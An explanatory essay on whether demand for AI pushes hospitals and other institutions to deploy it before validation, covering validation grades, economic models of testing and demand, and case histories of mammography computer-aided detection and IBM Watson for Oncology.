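# Does Demand for AI Lead Hospitals, Schools and Financial Firms to Deploy It Before It Is Tested?

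## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Hospitals, schools and financial firms have adopted artificial intelligence (AI) quickly. One common explanation is that patients, customers and investors expect "AI-powered" services, so institutions put systems into use before anyone has shown that they work. American medicine fits this explanation poorly. By 2025, 80.1% of the 2,017 US hospitals in one survey sample used generative AI (software that produces text, images or audio), according to *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Chen and Yan, 2026). In January 2026, only 42% of US adults were open to AI in their own care, according to a poll that Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) commissioned.

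The gap does not refute the account. A hospital counts toward the 80.1% if it uses even one AI tool, such as an ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Being open to AI is also closer to tolerating it than to asking for it, and the demand hospitals respond to may come from someone other than their patients. The trade outlet DHInsights wrote of "market forces compelling health systems to adopt AI as fast as they can" but did not specify the forces. Testing a claim like that requires terms narrow enough that the claim could turn out to be false.

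### What counts as demand

A demand signal is anything that indicates to an institution that patients, customers or investors want AI. It can be a purchase, a request, a survey, a share price or a manager's belief about any of these. Signals come from three sources. End users are the patients, students and account holders whom a system serves or judges. Institutional buyers, such as hospital groups and school districts, purchase AI for others to use. Suppliers learn from their orders what sells, and rival institutions learn what has become normal. Investors signal through funding and share prices. In health AI, they may reward the wrong thing. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that start-up valuations depend far more on regulatory milestones than on evidence of clinical benefit.

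Demand must be measured separately from use. If an institution's purchase of AI counted as proof of the demand that led to it, the 80.1% adoption figure would settle the question, and the claim that demand leads to deployment would be true by definition.

Managers' beliefs about demand can also differ from what anyone wants. Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, interviewed 55 people who worked in or with healthcare at sites in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. They found that some hospitals pursued AI to appear modern and keep up with technical change, reasons that don't depend on any patient asking for it. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* told chief executives that predictive AI, software that estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis, was becoming "table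 stakes" and that competitive pressure was rising. A manager who acts on that message is responding to a trade association's account of what other hospitals have bought.

Interviewees in *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, a study of eye care, reported that acceptance among patients and the general public encouraged adoption. A mistaken belief that patients want AI can put as much pressure on a manager to buy it as actual demand does, but the remedies differ, because a good survey of patients could correct the belief but would not reduce real demand.

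### Grades of validation

Validation is evidence that a system does its intended job for the people on whom an institution uses it. Validation has different levels, and an imaginary alarm that warns nurses of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) can illustrate them all.

The lowest grade is a test on stored data. The developer runs the alarm on last year's admissions, where the outcome is already on record, and counts how often it was right. This test is inexpensive, but it can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, a common and inexpensive test. Researchers can check its answers only for patients who also had an echocardiogram, the costly scan that settles the diagnosis, and disease is not equally common in patients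 who had the scan and those who did not. Suppose the software catches 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 are sick, it flags 180 correctly and 80 wrongly, so 69% of its warnings are right. Among 1,000 patients of whom 20 are sick, the same software flags 18 correctly and 98 wrongly, so only 16% of its warnings are right.

A prospective study, the middle grade, follows new patients as they arrive. In a silent trial, the more cautious form, the alarm runs on live records but nurses never see it. One silent trial showed that the performance of a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis (a blockage that makes the kidney swell) in infants had deteriorated. Joshi and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the format of the data. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for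 Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* notes that silent trials also show whether the inputs arrive on time and whether the number of alerts is manageable. In the other form, an interventional study, nurses see the alarm and researchers record whether they act differently.

The highest grade is a trial that measures outcomes. Researchers assign some wards to the alarm and others to usual care, preferably at random, and compare how many patients die. A randomised trial that does not measure outcomes falls short of this grade. Abulibdeh and colleagues count death, major illness, daily functioning and quality of life as outcomes that matter to patients, and they exclude diagnostic accuracy and faster workflow.

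Products that do broadly similar work can differ greatly in how well they have been tested. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists the best published evidence for commercial software that analyses images of the eye. RetmarkerDR Biomarker had been tested only on stored data, SELENA+ in a silent prospective study, EyeArt in an interventional study and LumineticsCore in a randomised trial. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* uses a finer, six-stage scale, which distinguishes between a proof of concept, a test on the developer's own records and a test on another hospital's records.

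In a local evaluation, the institution using an AI system tests it on its own data. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) asked hospitals about three parts of local evaluation: accuracy checks, bias checks and monitoring after launch. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) advises hospitals to ask vendors for validation data and known failures, then compare the system's performance on site with the vendor's figures.

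The need is as clear outside medicine. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) discusses the case of a rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. The ranking determines which applications busy staff see first, and staff may default to the top names, an effect that no accuracy score for the model would measure.

Premature deployment is routine use that begins before a system has been validated to the level that the risk of that use requires. The definition depends on risk because a wrong answer does more harm in some uses than in others, and because a person can catch some errors in time. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for heart imaging, ties the extent of validation to the intended use and the degree of human oversight. Under the checklist, a randomised trial may be necessary before software can safely support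 clinical decisions, while data from routine practice can be enough for lower-risk systems.

An error by a program that predicts missed appointments wastes an appointment slot, so a local evaluation on stored data may be enough. If a sepsis alarm fails to go off, a patient can die. Software that wrongly refuses a loan or accuses a student of cheating does no bodily harm, but the person affected may have little chance to get the error corrected.

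Some cases will remain in dispute. A doctor is supposed to read an ambient scribe's draft before signing it, which lowers the risk, but a tired doctor may skim. Testing also delays patients' access to a useful tool.

### How studies report an effect

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. The Ohio State poll of 1,007 adults found 42% in favour, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, so its interval runs from 38.5% to 45.5%, entirely below 50%. The interval accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for other sources of error such as a badly worded question.

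An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. It is easy to misread as a ratio of the chances themselves. Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, 48.8% of hospitals with record software from Epic used generative AI inside the patient record, compared with 15.6% of those with Oracle's. Use was about 3.1 times as common among Epic's customers, but the odds ratio is 5.2. Everson and colleagues reported differences in percentage points because these are more straightforward.

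A hazard ratio compares the rates at which an event occurs in two groups, counting at each moment only the people who have not yet had the event. A hazard ratio of 0.8 for death means that, at any given moment, surviving patients in the treated group are dying at a rate 20% lower than surviving patients in the comparison group.

### Four links in the claim

The claim that demand leads institutions to deploy AI before testing it packs together four statements:

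1. Patients, customers or investors want AI.
2. The institution notices this and acts on it.
3. Routine use begins before adequate testing.
4. Without the demand signal, the institution would have tested for longer.

Any of the four can be false while the others are true. If each were true in 70% of cases, given the ones before it, all four would be true in about 24% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24).

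Demand is already doubtful for some uses of AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), US adults are uncertain whether their care involves AI at all. Patients can hardly press for a particular tool they know nothing about, although a manager who believes they want it could still deploy it.

The most direct evidence on whether institutions act on demand is the reasons they give for deploying AI. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from autumn 2024 in which 43 non-profit US health systems ranked six goals for deploying AI. Relieving caregivers and improving their satisfaction was among the top two goals for 72% of them, patient safety and quality for 56%, and efficient workflow for 53%. Few ranked patient experience or market share that high. This is only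 modest evidence against demand as a motive, because each system gave a single response, most often through its chief medical, health or clinical information officer, and executives may be more comfortable citing tired nurses than competition.

Evidence that use began too early does not show why it did. A hospital can launch an untested alarm because patients demanded it or because the alarm came with a software update. The fourth link separates these cases. It is the hardest to show because it concerns what the same hospital would have done in the same year without the demand signal, which nobody can observe. Comparing the hospital with another helps only if the two are otherwise similar, and hospitals under strong demand may well also be larger and richer.

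Chen and Yan expected hospitals with fewer rivals to use less AI because they would feel less competitive pressure. After adjusting for hospitals' other characteristics, they found that use of any generative AI was 0.2 percentage points higher in the most concentrated markets than in the least concentrated (95% confidence interval −4.9 to 5.2). Competition therefore had no detectable effect on whether hospitals adopted generative AI. The study cannot show whether competition made them hurry, because Chen and Yan had no data on the decisions behind each tool or on how long testing took.

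Better evidence would be a dated record of a board moving a launch to an earlier date after investors ask about AI, or a comparison of testing times before and after a sudden jump in demand. Even then, a hospital might never have bought the tool without that demand. Demand would then explain the purchase, but the test might be short because the hospital tests everything it buys that briefly.

### Rival explanations

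Four other causes could produce early use without demand from patients, customers or investors. One is vendor push, in which suppliers drive adoption, for example by bundling a tool with software already in use. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals with Epic's record system were 20.2 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than those with other vendors' systems (95% confidence interval 15.9 to 24.5), after adjusting for size, ownership, finances and other factors. Epic's customers may differ in ways that the adjustment missed. Still, if suppliers drive adoption, it should correlate more strongly with the software a hospital already runs than with its patients' opinions.

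Staff shortages would favour tools that save clinicians time. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, 12 of 20 interviewees described pressure on the health system as a key reason to use AI, and those in eye care linked workforce shortages to stronger intentions to adopt it. A nurse's request for relief is not a demand signal in the sense used here, because it does not come from a patient, a customer or an investor. The distinction matters most for ambient scribes, the only one of the 37 uses in Poon and colleagues' survey that all 43 health systems were at least developing or piloting.

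The evidence that cost saving drives adoption is mixed. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reported that Eliciting Insights, a market-research firm, polled executives at 120 US health systems for 2026, and that its chief executive attributed their adoption of AI to financial pressures and workforce constraints. Goerss and colleagues heard more about efficiency and economic sustainability where managers had started a project, and more about medical quality where clinicians had. But few of the health systems that Poon and colleagues studied ranked margins among their top two goals. Cost saving also overlaps with investor demand in firms that answer to shareholders, because a shareholder who asks for AI may want it to cut the payroll.

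The remaining alternative explanation is that the rules never required a trial. Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) admits a device shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that insurers' payment policies cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has measured patient outcomes. Suppliers therefore have little reason to run an expensive trial, whatever the level of public demand. If the rules are the main cause, testing should be just as thin for obscure devices as for those patients request by name.

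## Why demand could shorten testing, and when it could lengthen it

Strong demand could lead a supplier to test more, because having more customers gives it more money to pay for a trial and more to lose if the product fails. But economists and political scientists have described several ways in which demand could shorten testing. They worked out most of them long before hospitals bought AI, and each depends on conditions that may not hold for AI.

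### Buyers who cannot see quality

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), Akerlof considered a used-car market in which owners know the quality of their own cars but buyers know only the average. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average quality of the cars on offer is then 0.5, so a buyer values them at 0.75 on average and refuses to pay 1. At a lower price, more owners of the better cars withdraw, and the buyer still refuses. No car sells at any price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

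The argument about cars also applies to sepsis alarms. If a hospital cannot tell an alarm that passed an outcome trial from one tested only on stored data, both sell for the same price. The supplier that paid for the trial improves the reputation of sepsis alarms in general but gets little of the benefit.

This explains why testing might be thin, but not why buyers would rush to adopt AI. Akerlof's buyers know that average quality is poor and stop buying, so his market shrinks, whereas hospitals have adopted AI quickly. One possible explanation is that real buyers misjudge average quality. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, gave 330 people 30 decisions each about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which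 three, six or nine were bad. Without information about quality, they overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and feedback after every round barely corrected these estimates. Participants who saw no label, or only an accuracy label, still delegated about a third of their decisions when nine of the ten systems were bad.

Akerlof listed guarantees, licensing and brand names among the remedies that markets develop for themselves. A brand lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. Akerlof also noted that firms attach new products to old brands to reassure buyers. That remedy could backfire with AI, because a hospital that trusts its records supplier may also trust an AI tool the supplier adds, whether or not anyone has tested it.

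### Hospitals that compete through equipment

Most patients come to American hospitals through doctors in the community, who pay little directly to use the facilities. Robinson and Luft (1985), in *The impact of hospital market structure on patient volume*, argued that this gives doctors a reason to want more equipment than a hospital would choose to buy. Where there are many hospitals, doctors can threaten to take their patients elsewhere, so hospitals duplicate one another's services.

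Robinson and Luft tested the argument on 1972 data from 5,013 hospitals, measuring competition by the number of other hospitals within 15 miles. Hospitals with more competition had significantly higher costs per patient and per day. In a follow-up on 1982 data, *Competition and the cost of hospital care, 1972 to 1982* (1987), they found that costs per admission were 26% higher in the most competitive markets after adjusting for wages, patients' conditions and other factors.

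*Hospital Quality Competition and the Economics of Imperfect Information* connects this contest to Akerlof's problem. When patients cannot judge outcomes, hospitals can signal quality through structure, meaning their facilities and staff. An "AI-powered" service could provide the same kind of signal on the day it is announced, before any test has finished.

The hospital studies support this only indirectly. Robinson and Luft measured costs and had no data on whether hospitals tested what they bought. They studied a period when insurers paid hospitals largely according to the hospitals' own spending. *Medicare and Commercial Inpatient Resource Use* used data from 2008, after payment rules had changed, and found lower costs per discharge in more competitive markets. For generative AI, Chen and Yan found no detectable effect of competition on adoption.

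### Patient groups and faster drug approval

Demand can also influence the regulator that decides when a product may be sold. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found that, after adjustment for clinical factors, the FDA reviewed new drugs faster when the richest organisation representing the disease had more money and when the media covered the disease more. Review times also varied with the number of patient groups. The party in control of Congress or the presidency made no apparent difference. Carpenter concluded that political influence works mainly through signals from groups and the media about which diseases matter.

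Patients also helped to change the law. The FDA took about two and a half years on average to review a new drug between 1980 and 1992, according to Olson (2002). Complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies led to a 1992 law under which companies pay fees to fund reviewers and the FDA is expected to review drugs faster.

This is the closest the older literature comes to addressing the fourth link in the claim, that testing would have lasted longer without the demand. But the agency's review is the stage that got shorter, and it begins once a company has submitted its evidence. A faster review is also not necessarily less strict. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that every 100 additional FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months. Pressure from patients may have sped up reviews partly by getting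 the agency more staff.

### When markets reward safe AI

There is also a reasonable economic argument that demand improves safety. If buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, a supplier that skimps on testing loses sales and reputation. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) accepted that argument for products in general but doubted that its conditions hold for AI. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

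Their main doubt is whether buyers and developers know enough about the risks. Buyers cannot inspect a complex machine learning model any more than they can inspect aviation software, and developers may misjudge how risky a system is. Buyers also do not bear all the harm. When a court buys software that estimates a defendant's risk before trial, a biased estimate hurts the defendant. Likewise, a school buys exam software, but the student is the one it may accuse of cheating.

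Competition can then shorten testing further. If the first company to market gains most, a company that cuts testing moves ahead, and its rivals cut testing to keep up. They finish in roughly the same order as they would have anyway, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues argue that drug makers do not behave this way because regulation, liability and market forces make them pay for more of their failures.

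The race depends on an advantage to being first, and Askell and colleagues did not assume that there always is one. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for the rules to settle. Askell and colleagues described their analysis as focusing on more pessimistic scenarios, and it does not measure how long anyone tested.

### An illustration: launch now or test first

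This invented example only illustrates how these arguments fit together. A firm has a product that works with probability *p*. If it launches now, it earns a year's revenue, *V*, but loses *D* through refunds, lawsuits and damaged reputation if the product is faulty. Its expected gain from launching now is *V* − (1 − *p*)*D*.

Alternatively, it can spend a share *t* of the year on a test that costs *c* and catches every fault. It then sells the product only if it works, and only for the rest of the year, having lost the share *s* of customers who would not wait. Its expected gain is *p*(1 − *t*)(1 − *s*)*V* − *c*.

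Let *V* = 10, *p* = 0.7, *t* = 0.5, *s* = 0.2 and *c* = 1. Launching now yields 10 − 0.3*D*, and testing first yields 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 1.8. Testing first yields more only if *D* exceeds 8.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 27, which is nearly three years' revenue.

The firm loses 8.2 by testing. It loses 3 because it no longer sells a faulty product, 3.5 because a working product is off the market for half a year, and 0.7 because some customers leave, and it spends 1 on the test. The first three losses grow in proportion to revenue, so demand affects how much the firm gives up by testing.

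| Case | Launch now | Test first | Testing pays better if *D* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay 10, tested or not | 10 − 0.3*D* | 1.8 | about 27 |
| Buyers pay 20, tested or not | 20 − 0.3*D* | 4.6 | about 51 |
| Buyers pay 4 untested, 10 tested | 4 − 0.3*D* | 1.8 | about 7 |
| Buyers pay 8 untested, 20 tested | 8 − 0.3*D* | 4.6 | about 11 |
| Buyers pay 4 untested, 20 tested | 4 − 0.3*D* | 4.6 | 0 (testing always pays better) |

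When buyers cannot tell tested products from untested ones, doubling demand nearly doubles the potential loss needed to make the firm test. This is Akerlof's problem of unobserved quality, with a deadline added. When buyers can tell the difference and pay less for an untested product, the loss needed falls from about 27 to about 7.

The last two rows qualify that result. If demand doubles for tested and untested products alike, the threshold rises from about 7 to about 11, so even well-informed demand can shorten testing if buyers will still pay a fair amount for the untested version. Demand lengthens testing when the extra money goes mainly to products that have passed a test, as when patients want AI that someone has shown to work rather than just any AI.

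Accuracy labels could help buyers tell good systems from bad ones, but may help less when most systems are bad. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, some participants saw labels that exposed most, but not all, of the bad systems. The labels did not change how often they delegated, but helped them choose better systems. When three of the ten systems were bad, they earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions than participants without labels, equivalent to 1.2 more correct answers. The gain was smaller when six were bad and statistically indistinguishable from zero when nine were.

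Prices were fixed and no real sellers took part, so the experiment cannot show whether labels induce suppliers to test. Restaurants provide better evidence. In studies that Erlei and colleagues review, prominent hygiene grades improved kitchen practices and led customers to choose cleaner restaurants. Public report cards for hospitals influenced patients' choices but also led to risk selection, which suggests that suppliers may game a grade. Laws against unsupported marketing claims are another way to make quality visible.

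### The cost of waiting

If a product works, testing it first delays its benefits to users, a loss that the firm's accounts capture poorly. In the illustration, suppose a working product brings its users a benefit *B* over a year and a faulty one does them harm *H*. Testing first loses them 0.7 × 0.5 × *B* in expected benefit and spares them 0.3 × *H* in expected harm. Leaving aside customers who go elsewhere, users gain from the test only if *H* is more than about 1.2 times *B*. That condition may not hold for a tool that saves lives when it works and wastes a little time when it fails.

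Critics of the FDA have long made this case about drugs. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* argues that a bad drug tends to get corrected because it produces visible suffering, complaints and legal penalties, while holding back a good drug produces no such evidence. The Hoover Institution cites the swine flu vaccine that the FDA approved in 1976, which caused temporary paralysis in a small number of people and brought the agency public condemnation. A commentary quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* says regulators get "no credit" for the lives saved by approving drugs quickly.

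This argument comes from advocates of lighter regulation, but its point about visibility is sound for a regulator. It applies poorly to an AI supplier, which sees lost sales at once but may have trouble seeing the harm, since a death after a missed sepsis warning can look like any other death from sepsis.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, concluded that society should adopt AI gradually when nobody yet knows how harmful it is. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt it more slowly the faster it improves. Firms that do not bear all the damage do not follow this path on their own.

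Their model assumes that knowledge about harm arrives with time, no matter how little anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only in use. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful system also does damage of 4, and next period's results count for 90% of this period's. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If full use reveals the harm and society can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to about 39%, because the first period also serves as a test. If society cannot stop, full adoption is best only when the chance of harm is below about 15%.

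Both assumptions are partly right for hospitals. A silent trial can reveal many faults without exposing patients to them, but hospitals can learn whether nurses will ignore an alarm only once the nurses hear it. Hospitals also learn nothing from early use unless someone monitors it. Gans's argument is strongest for an institution that monitors the tool and can switch it off, and weak for one that deploys it without those safeguards.

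Later papers propose a middle course. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning as coming from both use and the passage of time, since some side effects take time to appear however widely the technology is used. It recommends a cap on how fast use may grow, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that the regulator either permit release or require a test on a limited group of users and use the results to decide on wider release.

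### What the illustration leaves out

The firm in the illustration knows *p*, but no real firm does. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and optimism has a large effect in the illustration. With everything else as in the first row, a firm that believes its product has a 90% chance of working tests only if *D* exceeds 74.

The share of customers lost by waiting is also held fixed, although it depends on what rivals do. A 20% loss has little effect, since the threshold would fall only from about 27 to 25 if nobody left. If 80% left, testing first would lose money, and the firm would have to launch untested or give up the product. The kind of race Askell and colleagues describe therefore happens only if customers are very impatient or very hard to win back.

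*D* is the firm's own loss, which can be much smaller than the harm to patients or students, and insurance can reduce it further. In *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of 300 firms, using a language model to make the firms' decisions. Adoption reached 84.38% with insurance against AI failures and 74.97% without it. The simulation did not track testing before adoption, but in the illustration a smaller *D* makes an untested launch more attractive unless the insurer demands a test.

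Real firms also have more than two options. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) considers a firm that can run a limited pilot while the technology keeps improving. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, shows that rapid progress can make it sensible to experiment now and postpone full deployment, because a system installed today may capture little of next year's improvement. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Under these conditions, excitement about AI could lead to many trials and few full launches.

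The illustration also describes a seller, but a hospital or school that buys an AI tool often earns no direct revenue from it. Its *V* therefore includes the effect managers expect the tool to have on enrolment, admissions or reputation. By the same arithmetic, a manager who overestimates how much patients want AI will test too little.

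## Three hospital systems used before independent tests, 1998 to 2021

Hospitals used software to find disease and suggest treatment long before generative AI arrived. Computer-aided detection for mammograms, IBM's Watson for Oncology and the sepsis alert in Epic's record software all entered routine care before independent researchers had tested them thoroughly. Different groups pushed for each one, so comparing them helps test whether patients' demand explains early use.

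### Computer-aided detection and the Medicare fee

Computer-aided detection software marks areas that look suspicious on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The radiologist then decides whether any mark needs a closer look. The FDA approved the first product in 1998, after promising results in tests on stored mammograms, the lowest grade of validation.

For about three years, few radiologists used computer-aided detection software. Then Congress required Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans, to cover it, and Medicare increased its payment in 2002. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues measured the effect in claims for women aged 68 to 89. Use rose from 4.8% of screening mammograms in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003, when Medicare paid $19.13 for each use, Health Imaging's *AIM* reported. By 2008, radiologists used the software for three-quarters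 of Medicare screening mammograms, according to *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (Rao, Levin and colleagues, 2010).

Besides the change in payment, clinics were switching from film to digital mammograms, which made the software easier to run. But in 2003 only 5% of screening mammograms in a large US research consortium were both digital and read with the software, so the switch probably explains little of the early rise in its use. Rao and colleagues credited radiologists' wish to find more cancers, but radiologists presumably had that wish in 1999 too, when hardly any of them used the software.

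Patients played an indirect part. Fenton and colleagues reported that manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early sales and lobbied Congress for it. Women named breast cancer as a top health concern, and members of Congress may have feared appearing to deny them an advance in screening, but nothing in this account suggests that the women asked for the software itself. Congress had also abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so it had no body of its own to judge the medical evidence.

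The first large test in everyday practice appeared in 2007. Researchers gathered 429,345 screening mammograms from 43 facilities in Washington, Colorado and New Hampshire between 1998 and 2002, and used cancer registries to learn which women received a cancer diagnosis within a year. At the seven facilities that began using the software during that time, the number of women called back for further tests rose from 101 to 132 per 1,000. Biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 women. The number of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000.

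The researchers also compared overall accuracy using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect accuracy gives 1. The AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it.

That study was too small to show whether the software improved or worsened cancer detection. Only 156 of the women screened with it had cancer, so the share of cancers that radiologists caught with it could have been anywhere from 77% to 89%, compared with 80% before. The researchers estimated that a firm answer would take about 750,000 mammograms. Pooled results from several studies were somewhat more favourable to the software. In an editorial that Health Imaging summarised, the physician Karla Kerlikowske estimated that using it on 100,000 women would find 50 more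 cancers but also lead to 1,190 more false alarms and 80 more biopsies of healthy women.

*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using the software with two readers. That design can show whether the software can replace a second reader, but not whether it helps a radiologist who would otherwise work alone.

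A much larger study followed in 2015, covering 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four-fifths of them with the software. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared 91.6% of healthy women with it and 91.4% without it. The detection rate was 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software, in case they were still learning, made no difference.

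The 107 radiologists who had worked both ways caught 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. One possible reason is that readers pay less attention to areas the software leaves unmarked. The researchers urged caution about this result because it came from a subgroup, and radiologists may have used the software more often on difficult images.

The software did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that often grow slowly. Finding it early can save a life or lead to unnecessary treatment. An analysis reported by The ASCO Post estimated that the software led to treatment for the condition in 4,612 additional Medicare patients. It put Medicare's total cost at about $279 million, of which $163 million was the extra fee.

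Poor results did not reverse adoption. Radiologists already used the software on most screening mammograms a year after the 2007 study, and *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* gives a figure of over 92% of US digital mammography facilities by 2016. In 2015, Imaging Technology News (2015) reported, Fenton called on Medicare to stop paying. By then the software cost more than $400 million a year across all insurers. (These results concern older software, not the newer AI tools for mammograms.)

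Gans's case for early use depends on society stopping that use once harm appears. Here, wide use did produce the evidence, which a small trial could not have done because it would have included too few cancers. But use of the software continued, because insurers kept paying for it and a clinic that gave it up would have lost income.

### Watson for Oncology and the patients who left for Seoul

Watson for Oncology suggested cancer treatments. According to *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, it drew on medical literature, treatment protocols and patient charts, and learned from test cases and experts at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A doctor entered the patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". The recommended treatments were those that Memorial Sloan Kettering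 preferred.

Most tests measured how often Watson agreed with a hospital's team of cancer specialists. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects some of the results. In India, Watson matched the specialists in 96.4% of lung cancer cases and 81.0% of colon cancer cases. In a Thai study that followed new cases, agreement ranged from 95% for colon cancer to 63% for ovarian cancer. IBM reported 73% agreement for high-risk colon cancer at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in Incheon, South Korea.

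These figures measure how often Watson agreed with the specialists, which is weak evidence of whether its advice was right. Suppose the specialists choose the best treatment for 80 of 100 patients and Watson agrees with them in 90 cases. If the specialists were right in all ten disagreements, Watson was right for only 70 patients. If Watson was right in all ten, it was right for 90. The same agreement rate is therefore consistent with Watson being clearly worse or clearly better than the doctors.

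The agreement rate also depends on how a match is defined. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, counted Watson as agreeing with the specialists if their choice was in either of its top two categories. A system that lists more acceptable options will agree more often. Disagreement was not always a medical error, since in China it arose mainly because patients or the health system could not afford the treatment.

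An agreement rate also cannot show whether patients lived longer. When Watson and the doctors agree, the patient usually gets the treatment the doctors would have chosen anyway. Any benefit must come mainly from cases where they disagree, and researchers would need to follow those patients to see who did better.

South Korea offers the most direct early evidence that a hospital bought AI to attract patients. Gil Medical Center was the first hospital there to use Watson, in late 2016, and Pusan National University Hospital, on the other side of the country, followed in January 2017. According to Korea Biomedical Review's *Hospital introduces oncology, genomics for 1st time in Korea* (2017), the Pusan hospital's biggest reason was that local patients were taking high-speed trains to Seoul for treatment. The article reported that Koreans spent 51.5% of their medical money outside their home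 regions in 2015.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The reporter paraphrased Chung Joo-seop, who ran the hospital's precision medicine centre, as saying he chose Watson to win back those patients. When quoted directly, Chung spoke of "a sense of mission" to give patients the best treatment locally, and of getting into AI ahead of other Korean hospitals. The article was the first in a series meant to share the know-how of innovative institutions, so the reporter had little reason to press for a less flattering motive. The article also mentioned many inquiries from patients nationwide, but those came after the hospital had bought Watson. No board minutes or patient surveys from before the purchase support the account.

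Still, the commercial motive is plausible, because others used Watson as a selling point. Korea Biomedical Review's *Gachon University Gil Medical Center provides everything* listed Watson among the hospital's distinctions. Bookimed, a medical travel company, offered treatment with Watson at Gil and told customers Watson was "96% accurate". IBM had reported that figure as Watson's rate of agreement on lung cancer at one Indian hospital.

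Patients who encountered Watson seem to have liked it. Lee and Lee (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Oncology Clinical Decision Support System for Multidisciplinary Teams*, surveyed cancer patients at a Korean hospital. After treatment, 86.8% of those whose specialists used Watson reported a better view of the hospital, compared with 71.2% of the others. The Watson group was also more satisfied with how easy the explanations were to understand, at 9.53 points against 9.24. One of the two researchers worked at Gachon University, whose medical centre had introduced Watson to Korea. A hospital could see these results as a sign of demand, but the survey measured reactions to a service patients had already received, so it does not show that anyone chose the hospital because of Watson.

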